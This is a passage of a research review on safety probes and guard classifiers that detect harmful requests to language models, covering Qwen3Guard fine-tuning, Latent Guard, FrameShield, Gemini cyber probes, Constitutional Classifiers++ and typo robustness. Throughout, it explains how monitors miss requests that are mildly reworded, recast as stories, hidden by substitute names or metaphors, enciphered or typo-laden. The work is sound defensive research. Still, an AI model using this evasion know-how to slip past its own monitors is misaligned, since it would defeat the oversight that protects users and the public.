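If a guard's score depends too much on wording, training it on the same request in several wordings might help. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma answers 105 of those 197 when they are worded mildly. After each training run, Karne reset the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1% on the WildChat messages.

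| Harmful training data | Harmless training data | Recall on answered mild requests | Mild harmless prompts flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | No retraining | 24% | 1% | under 1% | 44% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts | 42% | under 1% | 14% | 46% |
| Three wordings | Ordinary prompts | 98% | 16% | 11% | 64% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings | 89% | 1% | 9% | 55% |

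Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests raised recall to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless prompts in mild wording. Indirect phrasing had appeared only in harmful examples, so the guard learned to treat it as a sign of harm. Giving the harmless prompts the same three wordings removed nearly all of these false positives but lowered recall to 89%.

Fine-tuning on several wordings of the harmful requests also caused false positives on XSTest's safe prompts. Fine-tuning on the original requests alone caused as many, so the added wordings weren't the cause. The false positives occurred because the harmless training prompts contained few alarming words.

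Karne tried to reduce false positives by adding 1,350 hard negatives from OR-Bench, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. In the guard trained on three wordings of both kinds, false positives on XSTest fell by only one point, while recall on the 24 other test sets fell from 55% to 44%, erasing the entire gain from training. In the guard trained on original wordings, recall on answered mild requests fell from 42% to 4%. OR-Bench's harmless prompts tend to approach a worrying subject indirectly, and all of them are labelled "safe". The guards apparently learned to treat that style as a sign of safety, even in harmful requests.

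This is consistent with the benefit of matched pairs, in which harmful and harmless examples share a topic and form, because hard negatives help when their style also appears among the harmful examples. Karne had more success with 450 harmless requests containing alarming words, each phrased three ways, plus a penalty for changing the guard's original scores on harmless prompts. False positives on XSTest fell to 5%, with recall on the mild requests still at 88%. But recall on a group of persuasive requests from the other test sets was 23%, down from 36% before these additions.

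The headline figures of 98% and 89% may partly reflect familiarity with the rewriting model's style, because the same model produced the training and test versions. That would fit the results with hard negatives, where the guard trained on three wordings of both kinds plus OR-Bench still caught 91% of the answered mild requests in Karne's own test set, even as it got worse on everyone else's data. The gains of 20 and 11 points on the 24 other test sets are a better measure of what the training achieved.

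Retraining Llama Guard 3 gave similar results but more false positives. When the training data included three wordings of only the harmful requests, recall on the mildly worded harmful requests that had been answered rose from 5% to 99%. With three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests, recall rose to about 90%, and the retrained model flagged 30% of XSTest's safe prompts.

### Why Latent Guard did better at first

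A recall of 24% is far below the 75% that Zhao and colleagues reported for Latent Guard on persuasion prompts with Qwen2 as the host model. Much of the difference could come from the threshold. Latent Guard's original threshold of zero puts no limit on false positives, whereas Karne allowed 1%. Raising that limit to 10% alone would raise recall on the mild requests that were answered from 24% to 50%.

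The prompts also differed, since Zhao and colleagues used ones that others had designed to persuade a model, while Karne used plain requests that varied in explicitness. Karne's version also took its harmful and harmless averages from other data, used a selected band of layers instead of all of them, and read a newer, larger host model. Any of these differences could affect the result, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

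Karne's figure covers only the mild requests that the model answered, and would be 44% if it covered all of them. Zhao and colleagues also tested on prompts that had got past the model's refusals, so both figures are for requests that the model supposedly answers. The choice of subset therefore explains less of the difference between the figures than it might seem to.

How researchers decide whether a model has answered may matter more. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from Latent Guard's list of refusals. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised, or refused in other words. If Zhao and colleagues' test prompts include many such cases, the models responded to them more cautiously than the label suggests, and the prompts' harm readings would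 probably be higher than those of requests that get harmful help. Karne used a language model to judge the replies, which avoids most of this problem.

The original comparison with Llama Guard 3 partly holds. At the same 1% false-positive rate, Karne's Latent Guard caught 24% of the answered mild requests and Llama Guard 3 caught 4%. But when Mishra and colleagues tested an exact copy of Latent Guard in 15 models on 2,248 reworded prompts, both harmful and harmless, Llama Guard 3 was better at ranking the harmful prompts above the harmless ones in every model. The choice of harmless prompts probably explains the reversal. Karne used ordinary messages, while Mishra and colleagues used harmless requests reworded to look suspicious, and Latent Guard performs poorly on those.

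On these prompts, Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62. At a threshold that flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about one in twenty, it caught 23% of the harmful prompts, fewer than the 32% the model refused. Increasing the training data from 100 to 2,000 examples of each kind raised the AUROC only to 0.65, still below the 0.75 of a word-count classifier trained on the same examples.

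In one part of this test, harmful and harmless requests had the same kind of misleading presentation. Latent Guard did little better than random guessing on that part at its original threshold of zero. Its miss rate on harmful prompts and its false alarm rate on harmless ones added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the model, compared with 1 for random guessing and 0.50 for Llama Guard 3. A high catch rate at that threshold, such as the 75%, can therefore come with many false alarms.

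### A probe inherits the model's misjudgement

Latent Guard and difference-of-means probes score a request using the model's own representation of harm. If milder wording weakens that representation, the score falls too, and access to the activations offers no protection. Chua and colleagues' comparison of three attacks is consistent with this. The two attacks that reword or obscure the request suppressed the harmfulness signal before the reply, while the one that gives the model a persona left it intact.

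A probe trained on more varied examples may find a better direction, but it can only use distinctions that the model already makes. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on three wordings of both kinds changed the guard's activations. The gap in harm readings between the mild requests that Gemma refuses and those it answers shrank from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations. Karne didn't retrain any of the internal monitors. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that some usable distinctions already exist. In all 15 models, a logistic regression probe with 2,000 training examples per class ranked persuasive harmful prompts better than a text classifier trained on the same examples. Over the whole set of reworded prompts, however, the probe caught no more than the model's own refusals did.

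A request disguised by domain substitution is even less explicit than a mildly worded one, because it never names its aim. If the harm reading depends on how plainly a text states its purpose, such a request should score low even when the model has inferred the target domain. Karne's mild requests don't test this directly, because they keep their original subject. Also, the judges who confirmed that their meaning was unchanged could see the original request, which neither the model nor a detector would have.

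## Separating a request's goal from its framing

Karne's results suggest that a harm reading mixes what the user asks for with how openly they ask for it. If the two could be separated, a detector could examine each on its own. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, trained a small network to split an activation into a goal part and a framing part. The goal is what the user wants, and the framing is how the prompt presents it, for example as a plain question or as a scene in a play.

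Framing usually hides a request's subject less well than domain substitution does, since a scene about baking still mentions flour. But the kind of split that separates a request's goal from its framing might also separate its target domain from its surface domain.

Farzam and colleagues describe a model's decision as a weighted sum of benefits and penalties, in which the framing sets the weights. Suppose answering a request has a benefit of 3 and a penalty of 5, and the model answers if the total is above zero. With both weights at 1, the total is −2, so the model refuses. A framing that doubles the weight of the benefit raises the total to +1, so the model answers, although the goal is the same. The paper uses this description to motivate examining the framing, but does not measure the mechanism inside a model.

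### Pairs that share a goal or a framing

The training needs pairs of prompts that have one factor in common and differ in the other. Four harmless prompts are enough to show how this works:

| Goal | Plain question | Scene in a play |
|---|---|---|
| Bake a cake | A: "How do I bake a sponge cake?" | B: "Write a scene in which a baker teaches an apprentice to make a sponge cake." |
| Mend a tyre | C: "How do I mend a flat tyre?" | D: "Write a scene in which a mechanic teaches an apprentice to mend a flat tyre." |

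Requests A and B share a goal, as do C and D. A and C share a framing, as do B and D. The network learns from these relationships alone, without labels that mark which goals are harmful.

Farzam and colleagues built a corpus of 6,269 prompts called GoalFrameBench. They started from existing harmful and harmless prompts and had GPT-4.1 write up to ten variations with a new framing and up to ten with a new goal. This produced 5,286 prompts. They also added the goals without any framing. To get harmless prompts, they replaced the goal of a harmful prompt with a harmless one. Training used more than 86,000 pairs.

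### The three terms of the loss

The network, ReDAct, reads activations from one layer of a model that stays fixed. It turns each activation *h* into a goal part *g* and a framing part *f*. Leaving out an optional extra term, its training minimises

loss = contrastive term + 0.5 · orthogonality penalty + reconstruction error.

The contrastive term pulls together the goal parts of prompts with the same goal and pushes apart those of prompts with different goals. Let *s*(A, B) be the dot product of the goal parts of A and B. With C as the only contrasting prompt, the term for A is

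−ln( *e*^(*s*(A, B)/0.1) / [*e*^(*s*(A, B)/0.1) + *e*^(*s*(A, C)/0.1)] ).

Before training, the two plain questions, A and C, may well look more alike than the two prompts about cake, A and B. If *s*(A, C) = 0.8 and *s*(A, B) = 0.6, for example, the term is 2.13. If training reverses the two similarities, the term falls to 0.13. For the framing part, B and C swap roles, so A's framing part must move towards C's and away from B's.

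The orthogonality penalty is the average of (*g*·*f*)², which is zero when the goal part *g* and the framing part *f* are perpendicular. It discourages the network from storing the same mixture of goal and framing in both parts, but perpendicular parts can still contain the same information. If *g* is (3, 0) and *f* is (0, 3) for one prompt, and (5, 0) and (0, 5) for another, the penalty is zero although each part can be computed exactly from the other. Farzam and colleagues also tried an adversarial classifier to reduce this shared information.

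The reconstruction error is the squared distance between *h* and a version rebuilt from *g* and *f*, so the network cannot discard information that is hard to classify without increasing this error.

Farzam and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under some further assumptions, each part would contain everything about its own factor. They don't prove that a part would contain nothing about the other factor, and they don't aim for that, because a fluent prompt cannot combine every goal with every framing.

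### How well the parts separate

Farzam and colleagues measured the separation with η², the share of the variation in a set of numbers that group membership explains. For example, if two cake prompts have the values 1 and 3 and two tyre prompts have the values 5 and 7, the goal explains 16 of the 20 units of squared variation, so η² is 0.8.

| Model | Goal part: explained by goal | Goal part: explained by framing | Framing part: explained by framing | Framing part: explained by goal |
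|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

In Llama-3-8B, the goal explains about twice as much of the goal part as the framing does. The framing part is hardly separated, since the framing explains 0.22 of it and the goal explains 0.18. The paper's appendix has different figures for Mistral-7B, where the goal explains slightly more of the framing part (0.26) than the framing does (0.25).

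Chance also accounts for some of each figure. Even with random numbers, η² averages about 0.1 when each group has ten members, and the groups here are plausibly that size because GPT-4.1 wrote at most ten variations of each kind.

### Detecting unusual framings

Farzam and colleagues' detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing part. It works as follows:

1. Compute the framing parts of about 1,200 harmless prompts, and find their mean and the directions along which they vary.
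2. Whiten the framing part of a new prompt: subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation along each direction.
3. Drop the directions that together account for 80% of the harmless variation.
4. Add up the squares of the remaining numbers, and flag the prompt if the total is above the 95th percentile for harmless prompts.

Suppose harmless framings have a standard deviation of 4 along one direction and 1 along another. The first direction accounts for 94% of the variance, so step 3 drops it. A framing at (8, 3) from the mean becomes (2, 3) after whitening and scores 9. If harmless framings follow a bell curve, the threshold is 3.84, so FrameShield flags the prompt. A framing at (12, 1) becomes (3, 1) and scores 1, so FrameShield doesn't flag it, although it was further from the mean before whitening. FrameShield therefore flags framings that are unusual in directions where harmless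 framings vary little, whether or not they are harmful.

One version, FrameShield-Last, uses the last layer. The other, FrameShield-Crit, uses the layer in the second half of the model where harmful and harmless calibration prompts differ most, so it needs some harmful examples.

Farzam and colleagues compared both with an earlier detector that Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, introduced. JBShield looks for two signals, a "toxic" one that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" one that distinguishes jailbreaks from openly harmful prompts. It flags a prompt only if both are active. In principle this protects harmless fiction, which might activate the second signal but shouldn't activate the first. JBShield had an average accuracy of 0.95 in its developers' own tests, but did much worse on GoalFrameBench:

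| Model | JBShield | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

FrameShield-Crit was more accurate than JBShield in all eight models, and FrameShield-Last in seven.

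### What the accuracy figures leave out

These figures don't include false-positive rates, but the F1 scores that accompany them allow an estimate. If *c* is the share of all test prompts that are harmful and correctly flagged, then

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + 1 − accuracy).

For FrameShield-Last in Llama-2-7B, accuracy is 0.58 and F1 is 0.70, so harmful prompts that the detector caught make up 0.49 of the test set (*c*), and harmless prompts that it let through make up 0.09. If half the test prompts were harmless, it flagged roughly 80% of the harmless ones, although its threshold should have limited this to about 5%. On the same assumption, JBShield flagged between a quarter and a half of the harmless prompts, depending on the model, and FrameShield-Crit flagged between almost none and a quarter. In Llama-3-8B, FrameShield-Crit flagged hardly any harmless prompts but missed nearly half of the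 harmful ones. Farzam and colleagues balanced the classes for training, but the test set may have a different balance, which would change these estimates.

The paper also compares FrameShield with Llama Guard on the original harmful prompts, but the two seem to have been tested on different sets of prompts. With Llama-3-8B, Llama Guard's accuracy of 0.60 and F1 of 0.75 are consistent with a test set of only harmful prompts. FrameShield-Last's accuracy of 0.96 and F1 of 0.86 imply that at least four fifths of its test prompts were harmless.

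FrameShield's success is also puzzling, because many of the harmless prompts have the framing of a harmful prompt with a different goal inserted. If the framing part contained only information about the framing, the detector would give both versions the same score. So part of its success must come from something else. Information about the goal may leak into the framing part, or GPT-4.1 may write differently when the goal is harmless.

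A test on unfamiliar categories of goal gives mixed support for the first explanation. Farzam and colleagues left some categories, such as fraud, out of the harmless reference set and then tested on them. This should barely affect a detector that responds only to framing, but FrameShield-Crit's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.65 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.59 in Vicuna-13B. In three of the eight models, though, accuracy rose.

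The main objection to FrameShield is that an unusual framing isn't necessarily harmful. Its reference set contains many harmless stories and scripts, so it may not flag ordinary fiction. But it might still flag harmless framings that are rare in that set, such as a teacher's explanation of electricity as water flowing through pipes. An analogy like this could look as unusual as one that disguises a harmful request.

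*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that other jailbreak detectors also flag harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The harmless prompts that were hardest for the detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) came from JailbreakBench, which matches its harmless prompts to its harmful ones by theme.

### Harmless requests in the same form

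To find out whether a detector responds to harm or to a disguise, researchers need harmless requests in the same disguise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, applied this control to refusals. They gave four chat models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, each in ordinary text and in an altered written form that kept the same words and meaning. A fixed template surrounded the altered text.

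They define the harm gap as

harm gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

| Model | Harmful refused: ordinary text | Harmful refused: changed form | Harmless refused: ordinary text | Harmless refused: changed form | Gap: ordinary text | Gap: changed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
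| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

When requests were in the changed form, Llama refused harmful and harmless ones at the same rate, 0.99, while Qwen still distinguished them fairly well. Counting only refusals of harmful requests would miss this difference, because all four models look about equally safe by that measure. Mistral looks much safer than it did with ordinary text, mostly because it refused more requests of both kinds.

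The models could restore harmful and harmless requests to ordinary text about equally well, so Llama's failure didn't come from an inability to read the text. Zhang and colleagues' judge also counted a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request, but excluding these replies hardly changed Llama's gap.

Llama reacted largely to the template. In a separate run, adding the template around unchanged text raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0.10 to 0.83, but Qwen's only from 0.11 to 0.12. With a second change of form, Llama refused 0.59 of the harmful requests and 0.41 of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.18. The loss therefore depends on both the model and the form, and results for one form may not hold for another.

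A detector needs the same control. Flagging 95% of the disguised party messages would be impressive if the detector flagged only 5% of real builders' messages, but worthless if it flagged 95% of those too. FrameShield's harmless prompts partly provide this control, because many reuse a harmful prompt's framing, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show the accuracy on those prompts.

### A probe that recognised its training examples

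Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out why the harm gap shrank. The model might no longer represent harm properly once the form changed, or it might represent harm but not use that representation in deciding whether to refuse. A probe could help only in the second case.

The researchers trained a probe on activations for requests in ordinary text and tested it on the same requests in altered form. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models, which seemed to show that the representation of harm was intact. They later withdrew the result because every test request had also been a training request. If a model can read the altered text, its activations for the altered and original versions may be similar. A probe that has learned to label "How do I bake a sponge cake?" harmless can then label the altered version correctly just by matching it to the original.

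On unseen requests alone, the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, below its score on unseen requests in ordinary text. The low end is also below the 0.654 that request length alone achieves. The drop suggests that the representation had deteriorated, but Zhang and colleagues consider 100 requests of each kind too few to be sure.

Any test of a probe on disguised versions of its own training requests has the same flaw. GoalFrameBench could have this flaw too, because it contains many versions of each goal. Even for the test on unfamiliar categories, Farzam and colleagues say they left those categories out of the reference set but don't mention leaving them out of ReDAct's training.

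### Looking for the target domain in the goal part

FrameShield discards the goal part, but this part may be more useful than the framing part for detecting domain substitution. Farzam and colleagues also measured better separation for the goal part. A detector could average the goal parts of openly worded requests on each subject, then find the average closest to a new prompt's goal part. A harmless story about cake would lie near other requests about cake, however unusual its framing. The detector would rely on format-independent representations, which some attention heads seem to provide.

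Some evidence suggests that a request's goal remains readable in a model's activations despite its framing. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed matched harmful and harmless requests in the same role-play and found that the difference between their activations stayed strong at the request, even where it weakened just before the reply. But the requests were stated explicitly, and domain substitution would hide them.

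GoalFrameBench varies the scenario around a goal, so ReDAct has no reason to learn that a crane can stand for a cake. It would need pairs that vary the surface domain instead. Here is a harmless version:

| Real subject | Worded as building work | Worded as a sea voyage |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise party | "Keep the client off site until six, and no lights before then." | "Keep the captain below until six, and no lanterns before then." |
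| Building work | "Keep the client off site until the concrete sets." | "Keep the captain below until the tar sets." |

The contrastive term would pull together the goal parts within each row, and the contrasting prompts should come from the same column. If the network had to distinguish the first party message only from the message about tar, it could rely on vocabulary. To distinguish it from the message about concrete, it has to use the clue about the lights. The message about concrete also serves as the harmless control because it is a real builder's message.

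The test set would need surface domains and subjects absent from training. Otherwise the network could memorise that "client" sometimes means the guest of honour, much as Zhang and colleagues' probe recognised familiar requests.

The training pairs could all be harmless, because the contrastive term doesn't use harm labels. Openly worded harmful requests would be needed only after training, to compute the averages used for comparison. Testing would still require a small set of disguised harmful requests. Karne's experiment gives some reason to expect that training on harmless text would transfer to harmful requests, since a direction computed from harmless prompts changed a guard's verdict on harmful ones. But explicitness is a much simpler property than the subject of a text, and no one has shown that a network trained on harmless subjects, such as parties and building sites, would recover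 a dangerous one.

Like any probe, ReDAct can't recover a request's subject if the model failed to recognize it. Even when the goal part reveals a worrying subject, the detector would still need something like the matched pairs on a single topic to distinguish a novelist's request for a burglary scene from a burglar's question.

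## Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both developed probes for screening messages to their chatbots. A deployed probe runs on every message, and nearly all of them are harmless, so it needs a very low false-positive rate. AUROC is a poor guide to how well a probe performs at such rates. Llorente-Saguer gives the example of a deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that catches only 30% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Real traffic also includes very long documents, expert conversations full of technical terms, and typos, which most research test sets lack.

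### Long inputs in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use only the prompt's activations, taken from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google later deployed in Gemini. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

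Some test prompts were close to a million tokens long, and the harmful request took up only a small part of the text. A small neural network turns each token's activation into a score, and the probe must then combine the scores into one. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, and nearly all of them score −1. In one version, ten tokens in a row score 5 because they contain a harmful request. In another, a single harmless word scores 5 by accident.

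| Prompt | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten high tokens in a row | −1.0 | 5 | 5 |
| One stray high token | −1.0 | 5 | −0.4 |

Only the last column separates the two prompts. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe works this way, except that it learns how much weight α to give each token's score *v*:

window(*t*) = sum of α·*v* / sum of α, over the ten tokens ending at *t*

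score = the largest window(*t*) in the prompt.

The full probe has ten sets of weights. It was trained only on short prompts, yet it missed only 3% of the long attacks, while a linear probe that averages all tokens missed 99%. A probe that used the highest-scoring token missed none, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

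The researchers chose each probe's threshold on separate data. Flagging an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack, and 25 times as much as flagging a harmless question about security. They then tested the probes on several kinds of prompt that differed from the training data, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the text and an instruction to classify it:

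| Type of error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
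| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks retold as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The last row is the closest to domain substitution. A language model rewrote each harmful request as a narrative, and an automated grader checked that the answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed twice as many of these requests as Flash did, although it did better on long attacks and known jailbreaks. Better ways of combining token scores evidently solve the length problem, but they help much less when the request itself takes a different form.

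An adversary who optimises against a probe can defeat it, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do little to prevent this.

### Passing uncertain cases to a second model

A probe costs almost nothing to run, because the model has already computed the activations. Running a second language model on every message is expensive. A cascade uses the second model only where the probe is unsure:

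- If the probe's score is below a low threshold, let the prompt through.
- If it is above a high threshold, flag the prompt.
- If it is in between, let the second model decide.

Combining the selected probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The best setting passed 8% of prompts to Flash. The combination can beat Flash alone because the probe and Flash make different mistakes, as the table shows for long attacks and stories. However, the uncertainty ranges of most of these results overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

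For a disguised request, the low threshold matters most. A request that scores like ordinary traffic never reaches the second model, even if that model would have detected the harmful intent. But the low threshold can be much looser than that of a probe used alone, since a false positive only adds some computation. In Karne's experiment, a looser threshold let the linear probe catch most of the harmful requests it had missed. A cascade could therefore catch many mildly worded harmful requests, provided that the second model also detects them.

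Developers have to check these thresholds whenever they update the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) recommends running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and measuring the false-positive rate again, which requires no new labels. Resetting the threshold this way restores the false-positive rate but not the share of harmful prompts that the probe catches. Developers need examples of disguised requests to test whether the probe still catches them after an update.

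### Judging the prompt and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that judges the prompt and the answer together, to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Testers found ways to make the model write answers that looked harmless to the answer classifier, which had not seen the prompt. Some of these answers used domain substitution, in the form of metaphors or innocent substitute names.

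The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier". It evaluates the prompt alone, then the prompt and answer together while the model is still writing. If the friends planning a surprise party had agreed with the model that "crane" means the cake, a classifier given only the answer would receive advice about cranes, while an exchange classifier would also receive the agreement. Including the prompt helps most when it explains the code, and less when it could plausibly have come from a builder.

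Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system and counted the high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but with so few vulnerabilities the drop could be chance. At the old rate, testers would find about four in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about one time in five.

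The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old system, so the researchers added a first stage, a linear probe that reads activations from every layer at each token of the exchange. The probe performed worse with fewer layers, which matters for disguised requests because the layers where a hidden subject is readable may vary.

Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout that shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's training error by *e* raised to its averaged score. A position with an averaged score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with −3, so the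 probe can give the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange a low score with little penalty.

In the final system, the probe reads all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision on those exchanges uses both scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score.

During a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It used about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight questions.

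The probe's and the classifier's scores on attempted attacks were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. This is more encouraging than Karne's result, where combining monitors hardly helped. However, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe and the classifier on the same specialised data and averaged their scores instead of flagging whatever either one flagged.

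Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. Karne's experiment is a reason for caution about this claim, because milder wording alone lowered the model's internal harm reading. The published totals for Anthropic's system also combine many kinds of attack, so they don't show how often the probe recognises a harmful request written in the vocabulary of another subject.

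### Technical terms and isolated high scores

Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of error to how streaming probes are trained. These probes score every token but learn from labels for whole exchanges. Training gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, so a few of them can dominate. In training data about biological weapons, those tokens often belong to technical terms, so the probe learns to react to terms that biologists also use in their ordinary work. Adding harmless scientific conversations to the training data had not solved the problem.

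He and colleagues changed the probe's training objective. They average the token scores over windows of 16 tokens, then average the eight highest windows to score the whole exchange. The probe must therefore learn to give several windows high scores in a harmful exchange, and to keep the average of the eight highest-scoring windows low in a harmless one.

With four separate windows and an average of the top three, the effect looks like this:

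| Exchange | Window scores | Highest window | Average of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, one technical term | 6, −2, −2, −2 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Harmful throughout | 3, 3, 3, −2 | 3 | 3 |

The highest window ranks the harmless exchange above the harmful one, and the average reverses the order. In the real method the windows overlap, so a single token belongs to up to 16 of them. One extreme token could therefore still raise all eight. The second change helps with this by adding a penalty for uneven scores:

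loss = error of the top-eight average + 0.01 · variance of the window scores.

The variance gives more weight to high-scoring windows. The penalty applies only to harmless exchanges because harmful ones may contain several separate suspicious passages, and penalising harmful exchanges made detection worse. In use, the probe keeps a running average of its scores instead of waiting for the end of the exchange.

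For biology, AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%. But He and colleagues report that their method improved the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% over strong streaming baselines. They also used a version of AUROC limited to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. On that measure, their method scored 14 to 20 points higher than Cunningham and colleagues' training method on biology in three models, and about 2 to 3 points higher on chemistry. Most of the gain came from averaging the top windows, not from the variance penalty.

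The probe still flags some harmless conversations. Long expert discussions produce high scores in many windows, so requiring several high-scoring windows doesn't prevent these false positives. The probe also flagged questions about how to win a computer game in which the player spreads a disease. These questions sound alarming but are harmless, the reverse of a disguised harmful request.

Averaging over more of the text could also make some disguised requests harder to catch. In the party messages, only the instruction about the lights reveals the real subject. If the probe's score rises only there, averaging it with the scores from other windows weakens the signal. Averaging works better if the model, once it has inferred the party, represents it at many later tokens.

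A test with ciphers supports the idea that a probe can detect a text's meaning when the model understands it. He et al. took probes trained on plain text and applied them to enciphered text. When the model couldn't read a cipher, AUROC was about 60%. After they fine-tuned the model to read it, the same probes reached 97% to 99% without retraining. However, the enciphered text, like the enciphered reasoning that Fang and Marks decoded, had no surface subject to compete with the real one.

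### Typos that the model ignores

A probe can also fail when the model understands the message. Llama 3.1 8B, asked for the capital of "Crance", replied that the user probably meant France and named Paris. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested whether probes are as tolerant of typing errors. They trained a linear probe on the last token of the user's message, using malicious and benign prompts from 29 datasets. They then added an average of 3.3 ordinary typing errors to each test prompt, such as a letter from a neighbouring key, a wrong capital or a missing full stop.

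| Test prompts | AUROC | Malicious prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| With typing errors | 99.25% | 85.4% |

AUROC hardly changed, but many malicious prompts scored below the strict threshold, and adjusting the threshold could not restore the original performance. A separate check also included prompts with much heavier errors. In 94.6% of cases, a language model judged that three chat models had interpreted the damaged prompt as the same request as the original.

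A single typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect faded to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Zenity Labs' blog post on the research, *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, compares this rotation with the 34.6° between two unrelated prompts. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the rotation was measured where the typo had replaced one token with another, while the 34.6° was measured at the end of the message. A typo ten tokens before the end rotated the activation there by less than 5°. The probe was vulnerable mainly because several of the typos came near the end, where it read the activation.

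Probes that combine many tokens were much less sensitive to typos. An attention probe and a probe that uses only the highest-scoring token each lost about half a point. When every second word contained a typo, they lost about four points, while a probe that averaged a small network's scores over all tokens lost 17. Training the original probe on prompts with typos brought it back to 93.8%.

The best remedy was to read the activation later. David and colleagues appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message, read the activation at the end of that text, and removed the text before the model wrote its answer. The probe then caught 98.7% of malicious prompts with typing errors and 99.3% of those without. This works because a typo's effect fades by the end of the added text.

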